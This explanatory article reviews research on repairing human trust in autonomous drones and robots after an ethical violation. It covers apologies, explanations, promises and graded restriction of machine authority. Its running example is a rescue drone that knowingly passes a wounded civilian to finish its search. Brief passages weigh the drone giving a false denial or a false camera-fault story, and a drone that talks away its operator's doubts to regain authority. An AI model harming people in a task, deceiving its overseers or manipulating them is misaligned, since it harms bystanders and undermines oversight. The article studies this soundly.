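# Repairing trust in a machine teammate after an ethical violation

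## What it means to trust a machine teammate, and to have that trust broken

A machine teammate is an autonomous system that has its own role in a team with people, such as a drone that searches one side of a valley while a ground crew searches the other. Like a human colleague, it can fail at its task or do something that its human teammates think is morally wrong. They must then decide whether to keep working with it and how much responsibility to give it. Researchers use the term trust repair for anything that people or machines do to raise trust again after such an event. They borrow much of their theory from organisational psychology, which studies trust between colleagues, and from human factors, which studies how people use machines.

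Researchers know far more about machines that make errors than about machines that do wrong. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of human-AI teaming published between 2015 and 2025. The studies examined performance most often and trust next, and ethics was not among the five leading topics. Predicting what follows an ethical violation by a machine means relying on research into machine errors and into wrongdoing between people, and it is not obvious that either applies.

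### Teammates, tools and levels of autonomy

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, asked readers to imagine a pilot who routinely sets an autopilot, then the same pilot flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but the researchers expected the pilot to accept the autopilot readily and recoil from the drone. An autopilot performs a fixed function that the pilot can easily check, whereas a wingman has to deal with threats that nobody specified in advance, so the pilot must give up some control and count on the drone to help when it matters. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows the difference between a tool and a teammate fairly well.

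Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, define a human-AI team more formally as at least one human and at least one AI agent who work towards a shared goal, each with a distinct role, and with some dependence between them. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, is stricter and reserves the word "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, with social bonding as well. The looser definition is enough here, since a machine's conduct can harm a team whether or not anyone has bonded with it.

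*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) points out that most research on teams and automation assumes that teammates share a goal, although goals can diverge when conditions change fast. A machine and its teammates may also agree on the mission but have quite different priorities in carrying it out.

Roles also vary in how much autonomy they give the machine. A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that runs from only reporting to acting without asking. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes these levels as varying amounts of responsibility that people give to an agent, in this case for making decisions. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten steps. At the bottom the human does everything, and at the top the machine decides and acts without consulting anyone. The steps in between include a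 machine that acts only after a human approves, and one that acts unless a human vetoes the action in time.

Critics objected that a single number omits too much. Collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out are separate functions, and a system can collect information unsupervised while still needing permission to act. For a team that wants to restrict a machine, a more useful notion is decision authority, the set of decisions the machine may make without human approval. Giving a machine a lot of authority also has a drawback that is easy to overlook. The more extensive and reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice what matters and be able to take over when they need to. The National Academies committee's glossary calls this the "automation conundrum".

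### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the definition of trust that most later work uses. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees don't want to bring it to him because they can predict his reaction.

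Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which they divided into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain, so an excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity means that the trusted party follows principles that person finds acceptable.

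Both halves of the definition of integrity matter. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs is following a principle, but will not seem to have integrity to anyone who rejects that principle. The three qualities can also vary separately, so a colleague may be brilliant and honest but have no particular concern for the person asking for help.

Applying all this to machines takes some work. Mayer and colleagues were describing trust in a party perceived as acting with volition. They noted that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines. They replaced ability with performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. They replaced integrity with process, meaning how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. They replaced benevolence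 with purpose, meaning why designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended.

The last of these translations is the weakest. Lee and See acknowledged that automation has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. People may also read motives into a machine as it becomes more sophisticated and humanlike. An operator who says a drone cares about the team may be describing what its designers wanted or projecting a motive onto the drone. The difference matters because an apology from the drone would address only the projected motive.

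Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system actually is for the task at hand, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See gave examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Good calibration also requires what Lee and See called specificity. An operator can have well-founded trust in one function of a system and very little in another, and a single overall rating would hide that difference.

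Calibrating trust is harder for moral qualities than for technical ones. A team can count how many casualties a drone detects, but it is much harder to measure whether the drone's priorities are acceptable. The answer can also depend partly on who is doing the trusting, as Tielman and colleagues observed of trustworthiness in general.

Lee and See used "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a system can do, which other writers call undertrust. Tielman and colleagues use the word in a stronger sense, for a person's refusal to be vulnerable because they believe that the other may act against their interests. In this sense, someone who has just met a new machine may neither trust nor distrust it. The stronger sense is more useful after an ethical violation, when the operator worries that the machine will do harm and not merely that it will do little good.

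### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what the operator does, such as delegating a task to the machine, accepting its advice, watching it closely or overriding it. The operator is the human who works with or supervises the machine and can restrict it. Trust usually increases reliance, but other factors affect reliance too. Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person takes a risk on another party when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. An operator's trust in a drone can therefore stay the same while reliance on it falls sharply because the next mission is more dangerous.

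It can make sense to rely on a machine without trusting it much. The National Academies committee, drawing on work by Erin Chiou and John Lee, noted that people may do well to rely on an AI system that performs a task worse than they would if this frees them to attend to something more important. An operator might leave the night's thermal scanning to a drone they consider second-rate because only they can direct the helicopter. People can also cooperate with each other without trust. Mayer and colleagues gave the example of an employee who works smoothly with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

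Lee and See also described operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. If a fire changes direction and the operator has seconds to move a drone out of the way, they may fly it by hand. An observer who saw only the controls would wrongly conclude that the operator had stopped trusting the autopilot.

Records of use are poor evidence of trust, because an operator who sends a drone out again the morning after a violation may have regained confidence in it or may have no other drone available.

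### Errors, wrongs and trade-offs

A performance failure is an act that falls short of the task through lack of ability but breaks no moral norm. An ethical violation is an act that breaks a moral principle or norm the team holds, whether or not the task succeeds. Tielman and colleagues report a similar distinction by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which concerns whether a system is reliable and competent, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is transparent, respects values and norms, and acts in good faith. In theory, a failure should damage performance trust and a violation should damage moral trust, but it takes experiments to find out whether people distinguish the two.

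Many cases fit neither definition neatly. Suppose, for example, that a search-and-rescue team is looking for hikers after a flood. Its drone plans its own route and can break off to mark a casualty by circling for several minutes until the ground crew confirms the position. Partway along, its camera picks up a wounded civilian who is not one of the hikers. The software identifies the person correctly, weighs the delay against the rest of the search, and keeps the drone on course to finish its route sooner. The drone finds the hikers, and all of them survive. A ground crew comes across the civilian only hours later. That evening the operator learns what happened from the flight log.

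According to the log, the drone made a deliberate trade-off, in the limited sense that its act followed from how it ranked its goals and not from a failure to detect something. If the camera had missed the civilian, this would be a performance failure, serious but familiar, and the remedy would be a better camera or better software. The trade-off served the mission, and a person outside the team suffered the consequences. Hardly anyone would defend the drone if it had ignored the civilian for no gain.

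In their model of trust, Mayer and colleagues proposed that people revise their view of another party's ability, benevolence and integrity after seeing how each risk turns out. This may leave the operator with conflicting views of the drone. It found everyone it was looking for, so its ability looks better than it did the day before, but its integrity looks worse, at least to anyone who believes that a rescuer should stop for the wounded. Its apparent loyalty to the team could both reassure and worry the operator. Mayer and colleagues discussed a manager who looks after one employee at other people's expense, and asked whether that employee could avoid wondering when the manager would treat them the same way.

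The drone's choice may also be defensible. The National Academies committee cited civilian safety and mission accomplishment as goals that can conflict, and it warned that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on a broader range of information than they have. If the drone's data indicated that the hikers would drown within the hour and that the civilian could wait, some of the team might withdraw their accusation after seeing it. If the software merely gave minutes saved more weight than an injured stranger, seeing the data would damage their trust further. The hikers survive in both cases, so the team cannot judge the drone's choice by the outcome alone.

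Blame also depends on whose instructions a teammate was following. Mayer and colleagues observed that employees may doubt a middle manager's integrity after a decision that contradicts earlier ones, then stop doubting it when they learn that the order came from above. Similarly, if the operator learned that a mission planner had told the drone not to stop for anyone outside the search party, the act would be just as bad for the civilian, but much of the blame would move from the drone to the planner.

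An act counts as "unethical" here if the human teammates judge it to be. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be a moral agent, meaning something that can do wrong and deserve blame, but the operator does not have to settle that before using the drone again. Integrity in the model is already a perception, and that perception changes how willing people are to depend on the drone. The drawback of this definition is that teammates can misjudge an act or disagree about it, and a team with poor norms may see nothing wrong in a drone that leaves strangers behind. Its advantage is that we can study what people will accept without deciding whether a machine can be a moral agent.

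The operator must now decide three things. The first is what the drone may do tomorrow, when there may be more people to find and no replacement for it. The second is what the team must find out, including what the drone detected, how it weighed the delay and who set those weights. The third is what would justify restoring any authority the team takes away. Without a standard for that, a restriction could last forever or lapse the first time the team is busy.

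There are three main views of how to proceed. The first is that the drone, or someone on its behalf, should repair the relationship by apologising, explaining the act and promising that the drone will behave differently. The second is that the team should immediately cut the drone's authority, for example on a four-step scale, and restore it in steps as the drone's conduct warrants. The third is that the act is a system fault, so people should investigate it, and people, not the drone, should be held responsible.

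## The view that trust is repaired by apology, explanation and promise

When people do wrong at work, their colleagues usually expect them to admit it, give a reason and say what will change. On one view, a machine teammate should do much the same. De Visser, Pak and Shaw (2018) argued in *From 'automation' to 'autonomy'* that people are moving from using computers as tools to having relationships with autonomous entities that act on their behalf. They drew on industrial psychology to propose that designers give these systems a human-like ability to build trust and actively repair it.

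This view starts from the fact that no machine is perfect. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, observed that people tend to stop using or redesign a machine that makes mistakes, although one misstep does not make it useless. A rescue crew halfway through a search cannot easily do either. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, added that people often reject robots after early errors that the robots could have learned from. If an apology, explanation or promise can keep a useful machine in the team, leaving it out risks losing the machine's help, which in a rescue could harm the people waiting.

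This view also does not require a machine to seek as much trust as possible. Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, describe later work by de Visser and colleagues on "relationship equity", a balance between teammates that changes with what each of them does. Both trust repair and "trust dampening", which lowers trust that is too high, can build up this balance. A drone that warns its operator about its limits may therefore help the relationship as much as one that apologises.

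### How each strategy should work

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) defines an apology as a statement that acknowledges both responsibility and regret. Acknowledging responsibility lowers trust because it confirms guilt, while expressing regret raises it by signalling that the person intends not to do the same again. An apology therefore repairs trust only if the regret raises trust more than the admission of guilt lowers it. People may give the benefit of the doubt to someone who denies blame, but a denial gives them no reason to expect that person to change.

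In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argued that silence, like an apology, fails to address guilt and, like a denial, fails to signal any change. Two laboratory studies with participants from two countries supported their argument.

An explanation works by changing what people think caused the act. If an operator learns that fog obscured a drone's camera, they have less reason to expect the same failure on a clear day. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then blamed external factors, its ability or its integrity. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it blamed its integrity.

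A promise commits the speaker to better conduct and directs attention to the future. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, suggests that promises work by encouraging people to forget, apologies by encouraging them to forgive, explanations by informing them and denials by misinforming them. The last description fits only false denials, since an innocent party who denies an accusation is informing people.

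Pak and Rovira treat all of these strategies as attempts at persuasion and apply the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology. The model describes two routes by which a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, the person has the motivation, time and ability to examine a message that contains real information. On the peripheral route, the person accepts a simple cue, such as the word "sorry", at face value.

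The route by which trust is repaired depends on the listener as well as the message. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that swerves and apologises without explaining why. A passenger who looks out and sees a pothole can work out the reason and may regain trust by the central route.

They predict that trust regained by the central route will last longer, and that repeating an informative message will strengthen its effect while repeating an emotional one will weaken it. These predictions come largely from general research on persuasion. Studies of trust in machines tend to measure it over short periods, so they provide little evidence about which repairs last.

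### Admitting a mistake and admitting bad character

Fuoli et al. note that specialists in crisis communication have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image. Kim and colleagues found that the value of an apology between people depends on what the person apologizing admits.

In their first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned an allegation that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return in her last job. Some participants heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, which was a matter of competence. Others heard that she had done it intentionally, which was a matter of integrity. The applicant then either admitted responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.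 Participants rated her on seven-point scales, with higher scores being more favourable.

| Allegation | Response | Perceived integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| She did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| She did it intentionally | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| She did it intentionally | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The incorrect return was the same in every version, so it was the alleged reason for it that reversed the effect of apologising. Perceived integrity also explained the effect on hiring. Once the researchers controlled for how honest participants thought the applicant was, the combination of allegation and response no longer predicted whether they would hire her.

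Kim and colleagues explained this by how people judge competence and honesty. Most people believe that a competent person can have a bad day but an incompetent person cannot perform excellently, so they infer little about ability from one failure. In Kim and colleagues' example, a player who hits one home run is still considered a home run hitter after striking out. People judge honesty differently because they assume that an honest person would not cheat at all, whereas a dishonest person may behave honestly when someone is watching or when it benefits them. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, someone who embezzles once is considered an embezzler. One proven act of cheating therefore counts heavily against a person, and many honest acts afterwards do little to offset it.

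When a teammate apologizes for a mistake, people can therefore easily discount the mistake and believe the promise to improve. But they treat an admission of cheating as decisive evidence, and they give little weight to the promise that comes with it.

Even denial, the better response, did not fully restore trust. In a pilot study, a separate group of students rated the applicant's integrity at 5.11 before they heard that she had filed the false return intentionally, and at 2.14 immediately afterwards. Comparing separate groups is rough, but it suggests that a denial recovered most of the loss and an apology very little.

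The allegation in the first experiment was hearsay. In a second experiment, with 444 students, Kim and colleagues added an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. When the ruling confirmed that she had cheated, her perceived integrity was about the same whether she had apologised (2.63) or denied it (2.72), but participants were much less willing to hire her after a denial (2.82) than after an apology (4.07). Denial no longer had an advantage, although Kim and colleagues were concerned that, on most measures, an applicant whose denial had been proven false did hardly any worse than one who had apologised.

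In these experiments, students judged a stranger, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to machines. A person's character is hard to change, whereas a developer may be able to rewrite a drone's priorities quickly. Operators who understood this would have reason to treat one bad act as weaker evidence of future conduct in a drone than in a person.

Some evidence suggests that people do not reason this way. Harris (2023), in *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, gave participants written scenarios in which an AI teammate showed a lack of either competence or integrity and then apologised or denied wrongdoing. Participants thought the AI's behaviour was more likely to persist after integrity violations than after competence violations, and after a denial than after an apology. But most of Harris's predictions about how these judgments relate to sympathy and expected change failed,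 and a follow-up with live teams was too small to be conclusive.

### Experiments with apologetic machines

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*, had 66 people make their way back to base in a task that resembled a first-person shooter game. A robotic teammate looked out for enemies and advised participants to take shelter or keep moving. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but an experimenter controlled it from the next room. The robot detected no danger on its second report, and then an enemy appeared.

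Every participant heard the robot acknowledge that its advice had been wrong. Some also heard it say "I am really sorry", some heard it explain that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which led to a wrong classification, some heard both, and some heard neither. Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the error and rose to 4.44 after the message. The rise was clearest among people who heard both regret and an explanation. It narrowly missed statistical significance among those who heard only regret (p = .056) and was further from it among those who heard only an explanation (p = .142).

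Kox and colleagues concluded that expressing regret was crucial, but their evidence is thinner than that conclusion implies. Each group had between 14 and 18 people. After the error but before any apology, the group that would hear both regret and an explanation had lower trust than the groups that would hear only one, so it had more trust to regain. The robot's violation was also a detection error that broke no moral norm.

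The study of civilians and soldiers used videos of a small drone scouting ahead during two house searches. In each search, the drone failed to warn of a danger, either a thief or a smoking explosive device. This was again an error rather than an ethical violation. Half the participants then heard the drone blame a camera fault and apologise for putting them in danger. Among 64 civilians, trust rose by 0.80 on a six-point scale after the apology and by 0.34 without one. Among 65 military participants, the apology made no significant difference.

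During a debriefing, a few of the soldiers suggested a reason: it was normal in the military to say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but uncommon to say "I am sorry". This is plausible, but the apology combined regret with a technical explanation, so the experiment could not show which part failed to persuade them. Kox and colleagues also analysed civilians and soldiers separately, and a significant result in only one group is weak evidence that the groups differ.

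The same study tested a way of protecting trust before anything goes wrong. In one of the two searches, the drone gave its advice with a percentage, such as 70% certainty that an area was clear. Civilians and soldiers both trusted this drone more overall, and among civilians trust fell less after the error. Unlike an apology, which comes only after the harm is done, a warning like this can help an operator calibrate trust by showing when to be careful.

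Esterwood and Robert examined whether a robot's attempts to repair trust work better on people who see more of a mind in it. They recruited 400 people online to check the boxes that a simulated warehouse robot picked. One group worked with a robot that made no errors. For everyone else, the robot made purely performance errors, picking the wrong box three times out of ten. After each error, it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent.

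Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as emotion and pain, and of intentional agency, such as planning and self-control. Apologies worked better among people who credited the robot with more conscious experience. Denials followed a similar pattern, but it did not clearly differ from the pattern when the robot stayed silent. The effect of promises did not depend on perceived conscious experience, and perceived agency made no detectable difference to how well any strategy worked. Esterwood and Robert measured these beliefs but did not change them, so the result may be due to other differences between people who see feelings in robots and people who don't.

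Webb and colleagues came closer to testing integrity. In their experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy," while the others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first.

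The explanation did not prevent the initial drop in trust. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who received the short message and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who received the explanation. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 6.21 in the first group and 7.89 in the second. The robot had gone back to helping everyone, so the explanation seems to have affected how players interpreted its later good conduct.

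A longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, gave weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points with the short message and 5.79 points with the explanation. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two were nearly the same size.

The robot's refusal made players less sure that it was committed to the team, but it was not an ethical violation. The robot kept a teammate waiting so that it could help a stranger, whereas the drone in the flood rescue put its team ahead of a stranger. Many people would admire the robot's choice once they understood it, so the explanation gave players a good reason to forgive the robot.

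### What the drone could truthfully report

A denial would be false, because the flight log records that the software identified the wounded civilian and kept the drone on course. An operator who heard a denial and then read the log would worry about the lie as well as the original act.

An accurate explanation would be that the drone's software ranked finishing the search above stopping for a wounded person. This would help the operator understand the act, but it would confirm their fear about the drone's priorities. In Bai and Chen's experiment, an explanation that pointed to integrity repaired trust least. The operator would probably respond better to a false story about a faulty camera.

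An apology has a similar problem if it includes an admission that leaving the civilian was wrong, because people find that kind of fault the hardest to forgive in each other. In studies that tested apology and denial after an unethical act by a machine, neither restored trust. The drone's message could accurately acknowledge that the drone broke a norm its teammates hold, but a claim that it feels sorry would be false, because nothing in an ordinary search drone's software corresponds to remorse.

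Whether the drone's promise is true depends on what people have done to it since the rescue. With the same software and the same inputs, it will make the same choice, however sincere its promise sounds. Suppose a developer changes the software so that the drone stops for any wounded person it detects and alerts the operator, who can order it to continue. The drone could then truthfully report the new rule, and the operator could test that rule before the next flight by running the recorded footage through the updated software.

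The most valuable message would have been the civilian's position, sent to the ground crew as the drone flew past. Someone might then have reached the civilian hours earlier. A percentage like those Kox and colleagues tested would not have helped, because the drone had identified the civilian correctly and the crew needed to know what the drone would do with that information.

### Scripted regret and checkable statements

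Critics object that a machine's scripted apology manipulates the operator. A designer writes "I am sorry" in advance, and the machine plays the words whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. If trust rises without a fix, the operator will rely more on a machine that is just as likely to repeat the violation. Esterwood and Robert warn that people may wrongly trust a robot that repairs trust effectively but cannot perform any better. They also report the argument that encouraging people to see emotions in robots is dishonest, because robots have none.

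The experiments partly support this objection. In the shooter task, an expression of regret with no information about the error appeared to help trust more than an explanation of the error. In the warehouse, apologies worked best on people who believed that the robot could have feelings, which gives designers an incentive to encourage that belief. But encouraging it may not always help, since Esterwood reports an earlier experiment in which people rated a human-like robot's integrity lower than a machine-like robot's after the same apologies, denials and promises.

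An operator who must decide whether to send a drone near wounded people again needs evidence about what it will do, and a simple "sorry" does not provide it. One could still reasonably defend the apology as a polite convention. Passengers do not think the recorded apologies for delays at railway stations express feelings, but the words acknowledge that they were entitled to better service.

A better reply is that a specific statement of what has changed gives the operator something they can check. They can't test "I will do better next time", but a message that names the new rule and the date of the update lets them find out whether the drone now stops for a wounded person. If it still flies past, their trust should fall. In Pak and Rovira's terms, such a message allows the operator to regain trust by the central route, based on the message's content.

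A detailed explanation is not enough if nobody can verify it. The players in Webb and colleagues' game could not see the person the robot was helping, so the same explanation might have reassured them just as well if the robot had been idle. A false explanation could manipulate an operator more effectively than a false apology because it sounds like evidence.

The operator also needs time to check the drone's account. Pak and Rovira predict that people who are distracted or pressed for time are more likely to accept a message at face value. During a search, the drone should tell the crew where the civilian is and whether it is stopping. The full account can wait until the debriefing, when the operator can compare it with the flight log.

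## The view that authority should be cut first and returned in steps

Comparing the drone's account with the flight log may take days, but the search may resume at dawn. Some people would therefore cut the drone's authority first, rather than start with an apology. The team would stop the drone from making the kind of decision that went wrong, find out what happened, and then return the authority in steps. The team would not have to decide that night whether to forgive the drone, or even whether it chose wrongly.

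The argument for cutting the drone's authority before the facts are in is that a needless restriction does less harm than failing to impose a necessary one. If the drone was right about the rising water, the team loses some speed for a few days and can then lift the restriction. If the drone was wrong and the team did nothing, the drone may fly past another person who needs help. The difference is not always so large, because people can also die while a drone waits for permission.

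This view combines ideas from interviews with military pilots, a theory about organisations after scandals and accidents, and a recent framework for teams of people and robots.

### Pilots as parents

For *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (2023), Lopez, Textor and colleagues conducted semi-structured interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. They then used thematic analysis to identify ideas that recurred across the interviews.

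The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They expected to feel responsible for its behaviour, so an unethical act might not lower their trust in it. Once they felt that the machine had matured, such an act would probably lower their trust.

This makes sense if integrity means following acceptable principles. An instructor whose drone leaves a casualty behind in its second week of training may conclude that nobody has taught it what to do yet. If a drone with three years of service does the same, the instructor is more likely to conclude that something is wrong with its priorities.

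To regain trust in a mature machine, the pilots would want to understand its processing, but they doubted they could. They would also expect the machine to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. Lopez and colleagues describe a tension between an infantilised teammate that cannot bear moral weight and an advanced one whose decisions may be too complex to understand. Pilots may therefore be unable to follow the explanations of a machine mature enough for them to blame. Watching how it acts while its authority is restricted would give them another kind of evidence.

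Parents usually limit what a child may do and relax the limits as the child shows good sense. The interviews were about trust and ethics, so the idea that the pilots favored a graded scale of authority is an inference from the parental role. The pilots were also describing how they expected to feel, and 14 people from one air force may not represent rescue crews or nurses.

The parental attitude is also risky because an operator who forgives a new drone easily may leave its authority untouched, even though the drone's newness does not lessen the civilian's injury. How much operators restrict a machine should depend on what it might do next rather than on how let down its teammates feel.

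### Organisations after a scandal

In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), Gillespie and Dietz asked how an employer can regain its employees' trust after a failure such as accounting fraud or a fatal, avoidable accident. They proposed a four-stage process that a team could adapt to a machine teammate.

| Stage | In an organisation | In the flood rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | Acknowledge the failure, express regret, announce an investigation and constrain any known cause | Tell the crew what happened and withdraw the drone's authority to leave a wounded person |
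| Diagnosis | Find out what contributed to the failure, accurately, openly and without undue delay | Establish what the drone detected, how it weighed the delay and who set the weights |
| Reform | Apologise and make amends where the organisation was responsible, and change whatever caused the failure | Change the software's priorities, its alerts and the team's own rules |
| Evaluation | Check whether the reforms work and correct them if they do not | Compare the drone's later decisions with the new rules |

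In the first stage, an organisation might suspend the people directly implicated, limit its operations, withdraw a product or warn those at risk. In its version of the process for managers, Reuters Events places this stage in the first 24 to 72 hours. It also advises managers to consider delaying an apology until they know who was responsible.

Gillespie and Dietz acknowledged a tension between speed and due process. Delay leaves the cause in place and makes people cynical, but a hasty response may address the wrong cause. After the 2005 fire at BP's Texas City refinery, the first account blamed individual employees, but the official investigation also found management lapses, unclear responsibilities and inadequate maintenance. Restricting the machine's authority early lets the team prevent a repetition while it takes the time to investigate properly.

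Gillespie and Dietz's theory also distinguishes two ways of repairing trust. "Distrust regulation" means using rules, monitoring, sanctions and other controls to prevent another violation. "Trustworthiness demonstration" means showing ability, benevolence and integrity through words and conduct. An apology with compensation demonstrates concern for the victims but does not directly prevent another violation.

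Gillespie and Dietz predicted that controls would do more to repair trust after a failure of integrity or benevolence than after a failure of ability. They drew on Kim and colleagues' explanation of why observers give little weight to a display of honesty after a fraud. A control that makes the fraud harder to repeat doesn't require observers to believe that display. If the same holds for machines, cutting the drone's authority should reassure the crew more than a week of exemplary flying would.

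Controls alone, however, are not enough to repair trust. An employee may believe that new audits will prevent another fraud and still expect nothing good from the employer. Likewise, a crew may be sure that the drone can't abandon anyone now, but not know whether it would do so if it were free to choose.

Gillespie and Dietz did not test these predictions. In *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey later used similar ideas to analyse how a UK utilities firm tried to recover from a fraud and data manipulation scandal. Their case study of one company can show how such a process unfolds but cannot establish which part of it restored trust.

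Some of the theory also applies poorly to drones. Controls on employees work partly by deterrence, since people fear demotion or dismissal. An ordinary search drone cannot be deterred, so a restriction works only by removing the opportunity to repeat the violation. Gillespie and Dietz also expected controls to raise trust more when an organisation adopts them voluntarily, because people then take them as a sign of real commitment. When an operator restricts a drone, the restriction is not evidence of any commitment by the drone. If a developer withdraws the function from its whole fleet before anyone orders it to, the crew may reasonably think better of the developer.

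Their principle of "congruence", that reforms must not contradict each other, transfers much better. A company violates it by teaching ethics to new employees but rewarding them only for meeting targets. Similarly, if managers judge a rescue team only by how quickly it finds the people on its list, the operator will be under pressure to approve every request to fly on, and the restriction would hand the decision to the operator without changing the outcome.

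### Lowering the trust that a task requires

An apology is meant to raise the operator's trust to the level the next mission requires. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team can also lower the level required. They aim for "satisficing" trust, which is good enough for the task rather than as high as possible. To reach it, a team can build or repair trust in a robot, dampen trust when the task is beyond the robot's abilities, or give people more control so that the task requires less trust. Changing the amount of control people have during a mission is called variable autonomy.

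Suppose, for illustration, that trust runs from 0 to 10. Mapping an empty valley might require a 3, while deciding alone whether to leave a wounded person might require a 9. The operator's trust in the drone was 7 before the flood and is 4 now, which is enough for the drone to map the valley but not to decide alone about casualties. If the drone only sends pictures and the operator decides, the required trust might fall to 3 for casualties as well. The two can then keep working together while trust is still at 4. The example does not show whether the restriction would also raise trust.

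On these numbers, the drone should never have had the authority to leave a casualty, because a trust score of 7 was already too low. Nobody noticed this because nothing had gone wrong yet.

No team can measure trust this neatly. Webb and Hunt suggest estimating it from behaviour, such as how often people delegate to a robot, override it or watch it closely, but they acknowledge that these measures need more evidence. They also imagine robots that estimate how much their teammates trust them and try to repair trust when the estimate falls. That would be risky after an ethical violation, because a drone that detected its operator's doubts and tried to remove them could end up with more authority than its conduct justified.

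People's trust, and how much trust they require, can also change when nobody has done anything wrong. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 and discussed how people's trust, and the thresholds for it, varied during normal autonomous flight. A restriction based on a single trust score might therefore start or end for reasons unrelated to the violation.

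Webb and Hunt's argument conflicts with the idea that good conduct should eventually restore all of a machine's authority. They hold that humans should be responsible for interpreting values in morally sensitive situations, and they expect some decisions to require more trust than a robot can or should obtain. If so, the drone might regain its other functions but never the authority to leave a wounded person. Some designers have already accepted such a limit. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a drone, not yet at the testing phase, that would help medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. Its developers intend it only to support the medics' decisions, never to make them.

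A permanent limit makes most sense when a capable person is available to decide. An operator with a poor radio link and three other urgent tasks may judge a casualty's chances worse than a well-tested drone would. Supporters of returning authority in steps can argue that the team should compare the drone with this operator, not an ideal one. Defenders of a permanent limit can reply that a team that cannot spare anyone to decide about casualties needs another operator.

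### Rules agreed before the mission

Webb and Hunt want teams to settle these questions before a mission, in a written plan they call a Concept of Operations. The plan would set out each person's responsibilities, what the robots must report and when the level of autonomy changes. An unreliable drone flying near civilians combines low trust with high moral stakes, so the plan would require closer human control. A slow rover that people trust to map an empty building could have full autonomy.

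In one of their examples, which is close to the flood rescue, a robot has to choose between continuing to watch a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian. They think the robot should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate.

This depends on the robot recognising that it faces a moral choice. The flood drone's software treated the stop only as a delay. A machine with the wrong priorities can't be relied on to notice when something important is at stake, so the rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on those priorities. For example, "ask whenever the camera detects a wounded person" is a better rule than "ask whenever the situation is morally sensitive".

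The plan also has to cover what happens if nobody replies. The team might decide that the drone should circle the casualty until it has just enough battery to return, and that a deputy should answer if the operator is busy. These choices are much easier to make before a search than over the radio during one.

Emergency teams often have little time for this and may be working with unfamiliar robots. Webb and Hunt suggest that each field, such as the emergency services, could standardise its approach so that a new team does not have to start from nothing.

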